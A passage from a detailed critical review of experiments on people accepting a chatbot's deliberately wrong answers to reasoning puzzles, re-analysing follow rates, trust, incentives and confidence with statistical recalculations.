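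Response times and chat messages would be less intrusive evidence. If participants typed their answers within two or three seconds of the chatbot's reply, hardly any of them could have checked it. A message such as "Is it 10 cents?" suggests a different state of mind from a pasted copy of the puzzle. Shaw and Nave list response times among the outcomes they analysed, but the main text gives no results for them. It reports how often people used the chat, but not what they wrote. Shaw and Nave also predict that people who surrender will give shorter justifications, but participants only had to enter a number.

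### Would people do the same with a human adviser?

People might also follow a chatbot because they rate software highly. Shaw and Nave cite research on algorithm appreciation, the tendency to prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, particularly on structured tasks. Someone can have good reasons for this preference and still check the answers. Testing whether the preference explains the results would require giving some participants the same answers from a person. None of the three experiments had a human adviser, so they cannot show whether the effect is specific to AI.

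In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that following a wrong answer does not mean that thinking stopped. They see surrender as epistemic deference, the familiar practice of accepting someone else's judgement without reconstructing the reasoning behind it. Patients do this when they accept a diagnosis, and employees do it when a confident colleague recommends a strategy and there is no time to think it through. They expect, without having tested it, that a confident human adviser who gave the same answers would produce the same high follow rates and inflated confidence.

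Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also call "System 3" a misnomer. They argue that people do not surrender to their own minds, so an AI that people surrender to must be a source outside the mind rather than a third system within it. This objection is partly about wording, since Shaw and Nave state that System 3 lies outside the brain. Bergamaschi Ganapini's group favours System 0, a rival theory in which AI filters and arranges information before a person starts to think.

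Some evidence goes against Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues' prediction about human advisers. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people decided whether to cooperate with a partner, based on the partner's past choices. Among people who judged that the partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from an expert. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues themselves cite a study by Glickman and Sharot in which AI amplified people's biases more than other people did, and they take the size of the effect as a sign of something other than deference. Neither experiment used puzzles with answers that people could check, so a human adviser might still influence people's answers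 on the CRT as much as the chatbot did.

In April 2026, according to The Capitol Forum's transcript, its host asked Shaw and Nave whether deferring to another person involves the same losses. Nave answered that AI is very easy to use, always available and never tired, unlike any human. Shaw added that a doctor or lawyer has expertise in one field, while people can outsource their thinking to AI on almost anything, and far more easily. These are good reasons to expect people to defer to AI more often, but they do not show that a person who accepts an AI's answer thinks any differently from one who accepts a doctor's. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues would call this a difference in degree.

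A stronger reply is Shaw and Nave's suggestion that people may come to believe the AI's reasoning is their own, and may not know when or why they deferred. That would differ in kind from relying on a doctor, because patients usually know that the diagnosis came from the doctor. The study could easily have tested this by asking participants afterwards which answers they had worked out themselves, but the paper reports no such question.

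*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a paper on students who use generative AI for maths problems, defends the distinction on other grounds. It argues that a calculator does one narrow step and leaves the reasoning to the student, whereas generative AI can do the reasoning too. On this view, surrender explains why generative AI reduced what students retained when calculators and search engines had not. This is a good reason to distinguish chatbots from calculators, but not from people, since a classmate who hands over a finished solution has also done the reasoning for the student.

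### When the puzzle itself recommends the wrong answer

Deference may even explain why people get these puzzles wrong without any AI. Levy, a philosopher, notes that most human knowledge comes from other people, so it is often rational to accept what they say. Their advice can be implicit. Employees, for example, tend to treat an employer's default pension contribution as a recommendation. Levy argues that the wording of a CRT puzzle is also implicit advice. The lily pad question mentions 48 days and half a lake, which suggests halving 48. A person who finds the question difficult has some reason to take the hint, just as a detective with misleading evidence can reasonably suspect the wrong person.

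Some support comes from Pennycook and colleagues, who found that students who gave the intuitive error scored no higher on a questionnaire about trusting gut feelings than students who gave other wrong answers. That counts against the simple view that people make the intuitive error because they trust their intuitions. Levy also discusses a finding that people with low CRT scores report using search engines on their phones more. The researchers took this as a sign that these people avoid mental effort, but Levy points out that it fits deference to a better source equally well. Both explanations also fit the Wharton results.

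The psychologist Jonathan Baron objected that some studies suggest versions of the test without a tempting wrong answer predict people's thinking styles just as well as the standard version. If so, a tendency to accept the puzzle's hint cannot be the main reason for low scores. Levy takes the objection seriously but replies that this evidence is still thin. Even if it holds up, low scorers may lack the mathematical tools for the problem, so it would be reasonable for them to take a hint when there is one and guess when there isn't.

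In the Wharton experiments, people with a faulty chatbot got the wrong hint twice, first from the puzzle's wording and then from the chatbot. But Levy's defence is limited, because he accepts that people who can see the right answer for themselves should reject advice that conflicts with it. By the earlier estimates for Study 1, people who consulted a faulty chatbot would have solved about 46 of every 100 puzzles without it, but missed about 27 of those because of it. Levy's argument is much more convincing for the 54 they would have missed anyway.

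A person may have stopped thinking about the puzzle even when it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. Shaw and Nave allow for this when they write that surrender is not inherently irrational. Whether relying on the chatbot was reasonable depends largely on how reliable it was and what the person knew about it, while surrender depends on whether the person checked the answer.

Levy admits that the evidence for his view is indirect and proposes an experiment in which people receive the intuitive answer from a source that they either trust or distrust. The Wharton design is similar, but every participant who had an adviser had the same one. Researchers could tell some participants that the chatbot often makes mistakes, and give others the same answers from a person. Levy warns that the results might still be hard to interpret, because people who find the puzzles difficult may follow even a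 source they distrust if they have no better guide.

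## Telling right advice from wrong under time limits, payment and feedback

A person who always follows a chatbot is right exactly as often as the chatbot is. To do better, they have to follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Discrimination is the rate at which a person follows right advice minus the rate at which they follow wrong advice, in percentage points. It is 0 for someone who follows all the advice and 100 for someone who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong.

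Shaw and Nave report both rates for every group. The last column subtracts one from the other.

| Group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

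People were poor at telling right advice from wrong in every group except the one with pay and feedback. The negative figure would mean that people with a time limit were more likely to follow wrong advice than right advice, but it probably comes from a problem in Study 2's follow rates.

### Sensitivity and willingness to accept

Someone who accepts nearly all advice can show only a small gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, even if they can tell the two apart fairly well. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, measures this ability separately from a person's general willingness to say yes.

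The theory assumes that every piece of advice seems sound to some degree. Right advice seems sounder on average, but some wrong advice seems sounder than some right advice, and people accept whatever seems sound enough to clear their personal threshold. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the difference between how sound right and wrong advice seem on average, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that they seem equally sound.

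d′ is the z-score of the follow rate for right advice minus the z-score of the follow rate for wrong advice. A rate's z-score is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. For Study 1, 92.7% becomes 1.45 and 79.8% becomes 0.83, so d′ is about 0.6. In Study 3, it is about 0.3 for the control group and 1.2 with pay and feedback. These values predict that people shown a right and a wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about 67%, 59% and 81% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

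The threshold, called the response bias, is the average of the same z-scores with the sign reversed. It is 0 for a neutral person and negative for someone who leans towards accepting. It was about −1.1 in Study 1. In Study 3 it rose only from −1.0 to −0.8 with pay and feedback, so that group didn't just become warier of the chatbot. Warier people would also have rejected more of its right answers, but this group accepted slightly more of them.

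*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4, not far from Study 1's, so people were also poor at telling good advice from bad. But the bias was +0.6, meaning that they mostly stuck to their own answers.

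Some of that contrast comes from how the studies counted following. Berger and colleagues left out cases where the person already agreed with the AI, whereas the Wharton rates count those as following. The Wharton participants had also chosen to ask the AI.

The d′ values for the Wharton groups are also rough because they pool answers from people with different skills and thresholds as if one person had given them all, and because they cover only the trials on which participants opened the chat.

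### The 30-second limit

Shaw and Nave expected the time limit to increase reliance on the chatbot, but it didn't. People under the limit opened the chat slightly less often (49.9% of trials, against 53.9%) and didn't follow its advice more. The limit did make the puzzles harder, lowering accuracy on Brain-Only trials from 46.9% to 32.6%.

Missed deadlines counted as wrong answers, so the 14-point fall includes both people who rushed into the intuitive error and people who ran out of time. The main text doesn't give the number of timeouts. This makes the fall weaker evidence that time pressure pushes people towards intuition.

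The study found no reliable change in how selectively people followed advice (p = 0.10), but the data are consistent with either a large loss of selectivity or no change. The estimated odds ratio was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10), where 1 means no change and lower values mean people were worse at telling right advice from wrong.

Timeouts might also explain why the pooled surrender rate under time pressure is 80% but Study 2's is 72.3%. This could happen if the lower figure counts a missed deadline as not following the AI and the pooled analysis leaves missed deadlines out. Since 72.3 is about 90% of 80, about one in ten trials where participants consulted the AI would have to have timed out. That is plausible, because participants had 30 seconds to read the puzzle, ask about it, read the reply and type an answer. But this explanation is a guess, because the main text doesn't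 say how the pooled analysis treated timeouts.

Study 2's follow rates have a bigger problem that timeouts can't explain. On AI-Accurate trials, the chatbot's answer is the only right one, so the follow rate should equal accuracy on the trials where people consulted it. Under the limit, that follow rate was 67.4%. But participants who opened the chat at least twice were right on 71.3% of all their AI-Accurate trials, including those where they left it closed. Both figures can hold only if these people did even better without the chatbot than with it. But people working alone under the limit got only 32.6% right, and Shaw and Nave report higher accuracy on AI-Accurate trials when the chat was open.

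The recorded follow rate for right advice is therefore almost certainly too low. Some participants may have opened the chat without asking about the puzzle and then solved it themselves, or the coding may have missed some matches. Studies 1 and 3 don't have this problem, but the group without a time limit does, since its frequent users were right on 80.0% of AI-Accurate trials and its follow rate was 80.3%.

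A rough correction is to assume that frequent users opened the chat on three-quarters of their trials and did only as well on the rest as people on Brain-Only trials. On that assumption, they were right on about 84% of consulted AI-Accurate trials under the time limit and about 91% without it. Both figures are above the follow rates for wrong advice, even if the higher figure of 80% is used for the group with the limit. People under time pressure therefore probably followed right advice somewhat more often than wrong advice, much like everyone else.

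### Twenty cents and immediate marking

In Study 3, immediate feedback and a reward of 20 cents and a lottery entry per correct answer raised the rate at which participants overrode wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. Accuracy on all AI-Faulty trials rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Dolan wrote that the rewards and feedback helped people double-check the chatbot's work. Shaw and Nave describe a "targeted reactivation of System 2" that produces selective overrides.

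However, participants who received pay and feedback also did much better on the puzzles when there was no chatbot. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Study 3 | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Brain-Only trials | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy on AI-Accurate trials | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy on AI-Faulty trials | 30.7% | 45.5% |
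| Share of right answers lost when the chatbot was faulty | 28% | 29% |
| Share of wrong answers fixed when the chatbot was accurate | 45% | 47% |

In the control group, accuracy was 42.4% on Brain-Only trials and 11.7 points lower on AI-Faulty trials, a loss of 28% of the right answers. With pay and feedback, accuracy fell 18.7 points from 64.2%, a loss of 29%. The paid group therefore lost more points, but about the same proportion of its right answers. The accurate chatbot also corrected nearly the same share of wrong answers in each group. In Study 1, 31% of right answers were lost with the faulty chatbot and 46% of wrong answers were corrected with the accurate one.

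The close match is partly luck. Each Brain-Only figure comes from one puzzle per person, so the shares in the table could easily be off by 10 percentage points. But there is no sign that pay and feedback weakened the chatbot's influence, even though the override rate doubled.

Both things can be true because people who can solve a puzzle are the ones most likely to override a wrong answer to it. Participants in the paid group who opened the chat but ignored it would get 64% of the puzzles right, so they would appear to follow right advice 64% of the time. If 87% of their errors were the intuitive answer, the share found in other studies of the original items, they would also appear to follow wrong advice about 31% of the time. Their discrimination would be 33 points, close to the 34.5 that Study 3 recorded, even though they never judged the advice. The same calculation for the control group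 gives −8.

The real participants followed the chatbot's right advice 92.2% of the time, so they clearly didn't ignore it. The main text doesn't give chat use for each group in Study 3, but the standard errors of the follow rates imply that both groups opened the chat on roughly 60% of trials, so they didn't avoid it either. The calculation still shows that better puzzle-solving could produce most of the rise in discrimination without people becoming more suspicious of AI. Better solving and greater suspicion are hard to separate with these puzzles, because working out the answer is also the best way to check the advice.

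Shaw told The Capitol Forum that the time limit and the incentives "shifted around the baseline", while the AI still determined performance. That summary fits these figures better than "targeted reactivation" does.

### Was it the pay or the feedback?

Study 3 can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, because participants received either both or neither. The money may have made people try harder. The feedback may have taught them that the chatbot made mistakes, or that the puzzles were tricky and their first answers were often wrong. The improvement on Brain-Only trials must have come from the money or from learning that the puzzles were tricky, since those trials had no chatbot.

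In the same call, Shaw described the experiment as one about incentives and did not mention the feedback. The experiment doesn't support the conclusion that paying people for accuracy doubles the rate at which they catch AI errors, but a listener could reasonably have drawn it from this description. Employers would find that conclusion convenient, because paying a bonus is far easier than marking every answer within a second.

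Adding one group with only pay and another with only feedback would have separated their effects. The existing data could also help if broken down by puzzle position, but the main text doesn't give those results. On the first puzzle, participants in the treated group presumably knew about the money but had not yet received any feedback. If they already overrode more wrong advice at that point, feedback was not necessary for the effect. If the difference between groups grew from puzzle to puzzle, feedback probably caused much of it.

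Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback separately in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment with 420 students, the AI was right about either all or none of the first four questions they discussed, and the researchers randomly chose which students learned the correct answers along the way. On the fifth question, the AI always argued against a correct answer that the student was confident about.

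With feedback, students gave up that answer on the AI's advice 67% of the time if the AI had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which is not a reliable difference. Feedback alone can therefore change how much people rely on an AI. But feedback is easy to learn from when all four marks are the same, and the Wharton chatbot was right about half the time, so its marks would be mixed.

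An earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues included an AI like that. When students received feedback, it persuaded those who disagreed with it 77% of the time on the first question and 54% on the fourth. On the fifth, a question each student had been unsure about, it persuaded them 80% of the time. Any wariness the students had learned did not help much when they had no firm answer.

Students' ability to tell right advice from wrong also depended on what they already knew. In two experiments combined, on the first questions, which students had answered confidently, the AI persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the final questions in the experiment with feedback, where students were unsure, the AI was no more persuasive when it was right (76%) than when it was wrong (82%). This supports the idea that people in Study 3 caught wrong advice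 mainly by solving the puzzle.

There is less evidence about pay alone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance even when the researchers rewarded accuracy. It also concludes that stakes affect whether such advice replaces a person's judgement or only informs it. So pay probably contributed to the Wharton result, but it is unlikely to fully prevent people from accepting wrong AI answers.

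### AI-Users and Independents

In Studies 2 and 3, Shaw and Nave also sorted participants by how often they opened the chat. They called people who opened it at least twice AI-Users, and the rest Independents. These are the accuracy figures for Study 3:

| | AI-Accurate | AI-Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Independents, no pay or feedback | 47.6% | 41.9% |
| Independents, pay and feedback | 69.2% | 59.9% |
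| AI-Users, no pay or feedback | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| AI-Users, pay and feedback | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Shaw and Nave treat the two groups as "thinking profiles", with AI-Users much more sensitive to the quality of the advice. Some difference of this kind was inevitable, because a chatbot can't change the answers of people who don't read what it writes. Even if everyone believed it equally, accuracy would follow the quality of its advice more closely among people who opened it six times than among those who never did.

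Sorting people by what they did during the experiment also spoils comparisons between conditions. Suppose a participant who gets feedback asks the AI about the first puzzle, copies its answer and immediately learns that it was wrong. If she never asks again, she counts as an Independent. Without feedback, she might have kept asking and become an AI-User. The AI-Users in the two conditions are therefore different kinds of people, and the rise from 26.8% to 40.6% on AI-Faulty trials is partly a change in who belongs to the group. Shaw and Nave preregistered the categories, so they couldn't choose the cut-off after seeing the results, but preregistration doesn't fix this problem. The rise from 30.7% to 45.5% among all participants is a fair comparison because people were randomly assigned to the conditions.

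This affects one of the paper's main claims, that an accurate AI "buffered time-pressure costs". Among AI-Users, the limit lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on AI-Accurate trials, compared with 14.3 points on Brain-Only trials, which looks like a buffer. But in the pooled analysis, which includes everyone, the limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points on both kinds of trial, though people still did much better with an accurate chatbot than without one.

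In Study 3, pay and feedback raised accuracy by 21.8 points on Brain-Only trials but by only 12.5 points on AI-Accurate trials, which contradicts the abstract's further claim that an accurate AI "amplified incentive gains". The gain on AI-Accurate trials may have been smaller because there was little room left for improvement.

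## Trust in AI and who followed wrong answers

AI-Users reported more trust in AI than Independents did, and people with higher trust scores were more likely to give the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. Dolan's headline presented this as cause and effect, with high trust leaving people "vulnerable" to surrender. The association is one of the strongest in the paper, but the causal claim is much harder to support because participants answered the trust questions after finishing the puzzles.

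### Trusting an AI and relying on it

Trust is an attitude towards an AI, and reliance is acting on what it says. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure the two, points out that they don't always match. People sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust much, and they may trust a system highly without having properly assessed its advice. In the Wharton experiments, the follow rate measures reliance and the questionnaire measures trust.

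Jones and colleagues found a similar gap in an experiment with 128 students who received no feedback. Students whose AI had been wrong on four questions in a row rated it as incorrect more often than students whose AI had been right on all four (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But on the fifth question, the AI still persuaded 89% of the students it had misled, against 90% of the others.

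### The three questions

Shaw and Nave measured trust with a three-item scale, citing a questionnaire on trust in automated systems that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. The full questionnaire has 12 statements. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) includes a similar questionnaire, in which people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree that the system is deceptive, that they are wary of it, or that it is dependable.

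Twelve items are a lot to answer after every task, so *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* developed a short form, partly by checking how closely each statement correlated with the total score. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) prints its three statements: "I could trust the AI tool", "I was confident in the AI tool" and "The AI tool was reliable". Shaw and Nave's main text doesn't give the wording of their three statements, so they may have used these or others.

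Participants responding to "The AI tool was reliable" are judging the chatbot they have just used. A statement such as "I trust AI systems" would come closer to measuring an attitude they already had. Dolan's phrase "general trust in technology" fits the second kind of statement rather than the first, and it also broadens the subject from AI to technology.

### What one standard deviation of trust is worth

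Shaw and Nave standardised the trust scores, so each odds ratio compares people one standard deviation apart in trust. In Study 1, the person with higher trust had 3.47 times the odds of following wrong advice. If someone followed it 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), a person one standard deviation higher in trust would follow it 93% of the time (13.9 to 1), and a person one standard deviation lower would follow it 54% of the time (1.15 to 1).

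The odds ratio for consulting the chatbot was 1.64. The percentages in the table come from applying both ratios to the Study 1 averages and are not in the paper.

| AI-Faulty trials, Study 1 | Trust one SD below average | Average trust | Trust one SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 41% | 53% | 65% |
| Followed its answer, if consulted | 54% | 80% | 93% |
| Consulted it and followed its answer | 22% | 42% | 60% |

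The real differences are probably smaller, because odds ratios from the paper's models exaggerate differences between group averages. For right versus wrong advice, the odds ratio was 14 in the model but 5.3 when calculated from the raw percentages. If the trust effect shrinks in the same proportion (on a logarithmic scale), the follow rates become about 65% and 90% instead of 54% and 93%, which is still a large difference.

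The third Study 1 result is harder to interpret. Shaw and Nave report an odds ratio of 0.36 for answering AI-Faulty puzzles correctly. Applying it to the average accuracy of 31.5% gives 14% for people one standard deviation above average in trust and 56% for those one below. But 56% is well above the 45.8% that people scored with no chatbot. Some of that difference is the same exaggeration. The models described in the notes to the relevant figure also include an interaction between trust and trial type, and 0.36 may be that interaction. If so, it measures how much the gap between AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty trials widens with trust, rather than the effect on AI-Faulty trials alone.

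In the pooled data, each standard-deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of surrender rather than offloading by 4.36. Excluding failed overrides, surrender made up 79% of trials on average, so the ratio implies about 94% for people one standard deviation above average in trust and 46% for people one below. Only correct overrides count as offloading, so this measure also depends on skill.

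### Did trusting people gain more from right answers?

If trusting people follow all advice more readily, their accuracy should fall more when the chatbot is wrong and rise more when it is right. The pooled analysis found an interaction between trust and advice quality with an odds ratio of 2.81, meaning that the effect of advice quality grows with trust. Overall, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. If that ratio applies to a person of average trust, it rises to about 45 for someone one standard deviation above average (16.07 × 2.81) and falls to under 6 for someone one standard deviation below.

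The interaction doesn't show whether the gap was larger for people who trusted AI more because they did worse on AI-Faulty trials, better on AI-Accurate trials, or both. The main text gives no separate trust coefficient for AI-Accurate trials.

Other results suggest that it was both. People who trusted AI more opened the chat more often, and opening it helped when the chatbot was right. In Study 2, trust also predicted following the chatbot across all trials where people consulted it (odds ratio about 2.5), and on AI-Accurate trials, following the chatbot meant answering correctly.

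AI-Users were the more trusting group in Study 2, so comparing the user groups gives a rough check on the overall balance. The averages below assume equal numbers of AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty trials.

| Study 2 accuracy | AI-Users, AI-Accurate | AI-Users, AI-Faulty | AI-Users, average | Independents, all trials with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.0% | 20.4% | 50.2% | 51.5% |
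| 30-second limit | 71.3% | 12.1% | 41.7% | 34.0% |

When the chatbot was wrong half the time, the more trusting group did about as well as the others if there was no time limit, and better if there was one. The groups also differed in ways other than trust, so this is weak evidence about the effect of trust. But it is a reason to be careful with the word "vulnerable", which fits only their results on AI-Faulty trials. Whether people trusted the chatbot more than its accuracy justified is a separate question about calibration.

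### 485 people and 2,269 degrees of freedom

In Study 2, AI-Users averaged 4.44 on the trust scale and Independents averaged 3.45. Shaw and Nave report this difference as t(2269) = 14.98. Here *t* is the difference divided by its standard error, and 2269 is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations behind the comparison. The study had 485 participants, so a comparison between two groups of them should have at most 483 degrees of freedom.

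The likely explanation is that the analysis used one row per trial. Each person had six puzzles with the chatbot, which makes 2,910 rows, and a test that allows for unequal variances would then give a figure in this range. But each person filled in the trust questionnaire only once, so copying the score into six rows adds no information about how trusting people are. Counting the copies as separate people makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six.

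Undoing this lowers *t* from 15 to about 6 and widens the 95% confidence interval for the difference in trust from 0.86–1.12 points to roughly 0.7–1.3, which is still well above zero. Shaw and Nave also report a regression of chat use on trust in the same study, with *t* = 5.32 and a p-value that matches about 480 degrees of freedom, so that analysis seems to have counted people correctly.

The correction matters more for need for cognition, on which AI-Users scored 3.36 and Independents 3.57. It lowers *t* from 6.2 to about 2.5 and raises the p-value from less than one in a billion to about 0.01.

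### Fluid intelligence and the enjoyment of thinking

Fluid intelligence and need for cognition mostly showed the opposite association from trust. The table gives odds ratios per standard deviation, which for Study 2 are converted from the logarithms Shaw and Nave report. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| | Trust in AI | Fluid intelligence | Need for cognition |
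|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the chatbot, Study 1 | 1.64 | 0.70* | 0.65 |
| Following wrong advice, Study 1 | 3.47 | 0.23 | 0.74* |
| Following advice, Study 2 | 2.51 | 1.09* | 0.84* |
| Gap between AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty accuracy, pooled | 2.81 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Surrender over offloading, pooled | 4.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Fluid intelligence had the largest effect of any trait in Study 1, with an odds ratio of 0.23. With the same 80% follow rate as the starting point, this implies that people one standard deviation above average followed wrong advice about 48% of the time.

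The effect of fluid intelligence does not appear in Study 2. The two studies seem to have measured different things, so this may not be a failed replication. Study 1 measured how often people followed wrong advice, whereas Study 2's model appears to cover right and wrong advice together. People with higher fluid intelligence should follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often, and these tendencies cancel out in a combined measure. Trust had an effect in both studies, as it would if trusting people accept more advice of either kind. In signal detection terms, fluid intelligence would then be associated with greater sensitivity to whether advice is right, and trust with a lower threshold for accepting it.

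Fluid intelligence didn't predict who used the chatbot in Study 2 either. AI-Users averaged 6.12 on the 13-item test and Independents 6.16.

The evidence on need for cognition is weaker. Dolan wrote that people who enjoy deep thinking recognised and rejected wrong outputs more often. In Study 1, they opened the chat less often and were more accurate on AI-Faulty trials, but once they had consulted the chatbot, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. However, the pooled comparison of surrender with offloading supports Dolan's claim. Across three experiments, Jones and colleagues found that an AI's success in persuading students fell by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, a small effect.

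In Study 2, people high in need for cognition tended to be less likely to use AI at all, but the trend was not significant. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) tested the same trait on other tasks and found no significant link with AI use, though favourable attitudes to AI did predict it.

Study 1 also measured how much people wanted definite answers. Those who scored higher were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers (odds ratio 2.11, p = 0.036), but they didn't use it more, and their accuracy was no different. The link could easily be chance, since it is a single result just under the usual significance threshold and the later studies dropped the scale.

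### Which came first, the trust or the following?

Participants rated their trust in AI after answering the questions, so catching a wrong answer could have lowered their rating. Suppose two participants start with the same attitude to AI and both ask a faulty chatbot about the bat and ball. One does the sum, finds that 10 cents can't be right and types 5. The other types 10 without noticing a problem. If catching ChatGPT's error leads the first participant to report less trust than the second, the data will link higher trust to following wrong advice, even though trust didn't influence either participant's answer.

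It is unknown how much of the association arose this way, but experience can change such ratings. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students who received feedback on an AI of randomly assigned accuracy then rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. The average rating was 4.1 out of 7 for an AI that had been right on the first four questions, 3.9 for one that had been right half the time, like the Wharton chatbot, and 2.5 for one that had been wrong on all four. Without feedback, the differences were not statistically significant. So a few puzzles with a half-reliable chatbot might not lower average trust by much, but they could still lower it among the people who caught the errors, whose scores are the ones that matter here.

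Shaw and Nave's experiments could help settle this. In Study 3's treated group, participants who copied a wrong answer immediately saw that it was wrong. If following wrong advice raises trust only because people don't notice the error, the association between trust and following wrong answers should weaken or even reverse in that group, but it should remain if trust is what leads people to follow the advice. The main text has no separate trust results for Study 3.

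By chance, some participants also received wrong AI answers on more puzzles than others did. Comparing their trust scores would show whether wrong answers lower trust, without prior differences between participants skewing the result. Shaw and Nave report this kind of check for confidence, but not for trust.

Past use of AI could also explain both trusting it and following its answers. A person who has used ChatGPT happily for a year may start the study with a high opinion of it and a habit of copying its answers, and the habit alone could lead them to follow wrong ones. Shaw similarly told The Capitol Forum that people first rely on AI for structured tasks such as coding, come to trust it because it does them well, and then rely on it in areas where it is less accurate.

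Low ability is a less likely explanation. If people who struggle with reasoning both trust AI and copy it, trust should correlate with fluid intelligence, but the correlations among the questionnaires and tests in Study 1 were all between −0.19 and 0.18, so any two measures shared less than 4% of their variance. People who find this particular kind of puzzle hard might still rely on the chatbot and trust it.

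Some people say that distrust made them check. One participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". In that study, self-reported reliance correlated with following the AI's recommendations (0.43). But the study also reports negative correlations within individual explanation conditions, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure, so it adds little support.

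A better test would measure trust days before the puzzles or vary it at random. Jones and colleagues came close by randomising the AI's track record. When students got feedback, a good record made them more likely to follow the AI, even when its advice was a single line naming a wrong answer. They accepted that answer 25% of the time after a good record and 6% after a bad one. People evidently follow a source more when they have seen it be right, but this doesn't establish that the general attitude to AI they bring to the laboratory has the same effect.

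### Trust and study habits among 299 students

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) looked at trust over a longer period than one session. They surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and three habits: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why something works, and thinking critically. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported significantly weaker habits. Prior experience with AI didn't protect them, and students who were more confident with computers, keener on technology or more willing to take risks were more prone to the effect.

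The survey results fit the idea that trust and disengagement go together outside the laboratory, but they can't show that students accepted wrong answers. Students described their own thinking, and those who rely on AI may simply be more modest or candid about their study habits.

The causal direction is no clearer than in the Wharton data. Choudhuri and colleagues used structural equation modelling, in which researchers specify which of the things they measured affect which others, then estimate the strength of each link. In their model, trust leads to routine use, which leads to weaker habits. The estimates can't rule out the reverse, that students who never much liked reflecting on their coursework took to AI more readily.

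Shaw and Nave in effect assume that one of these causal links runs the other way. They treat need for cognition as a stable trait that protects people from surrender, while Choudhuri and colleagues treat a very similar trait, the need for understanding, as something that routine AI use wears down. Both could be true, and Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a cycle in which weaker habits lead to more reliance. Testing this would require following the same students over time.

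## Confidence with and without the chatbot

In Study 1, people with the chatbot rated their overall confidence at an average of 77.0 on a slider, compared with 65.3 for the Brain-Only group. The difference of 11.7 points has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Shaw and Nave assigned chatbot access at random, so they can conclude that access raised confidence.

The two groups' confidence levels still overlapped a good deal. The difference was 0.54 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person with the chatbot would be more confident than a randomly chosen person without it about 65% of the time.

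Nave told The Capitol Forum that increased confidence is the second sign of surrender, the first being a fall in accuracy when the AI is wrong. People end up "confidently wrong", Nave said. But people should be more confident if they are right more often, so the confidence ratings mean little without the accuracy figures.

### Did wrong advice lower confidence?

The chatbot was wrong on more puzzles for some participants than for others, by chance. In Study 1, confidence fell by an estimated 1.14 points for each additional wrong answer from the chatbot, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.88-point fall to a 0.61-point rise. Shaw and Nave report no significant decline because the interval includes zero.

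Errors may still have had an effect. The data are consistent with a fall of 2.88 points per faulty trial, which would add up to a 20-point difference between a person whose chatbot was always right and one whose chatbot was always wrong. The test was also fairly weak. Most participants would have had between two and five faulty trials, and they kept the chat closed on nearly half of them, so having an extra faulty trial often didn't mean seeing an extra wrong answer.

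Confidence fell by less than accuracy did. When a faulty trial replaced an accurate one, the chance of a right answer on that puzzle dropped from 71.0% to 31.5%, which takes about 5.6 points off a person's average score over seven puzzles. People who knew how well they were doing would have lowered their confidence by a similar amount, but even the largest drop within the interval, 2.88 points, is only about half that. Participants may still have noticed some of the chatbot's errors.

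### The overconfidence gap

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on AI and people's judgement of their own performance, describes people as perfectly calibrated if, for example, they are right about 70% of the time when they report 70% confidence. The overconfidence gap is a cruder measure, average confidence minus average accuracy. Shaw and Nave don't report this gap, but their figures are enough to calculate it.

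| Study 1 | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Only | 65.3 | 45.8% | 19.5 |
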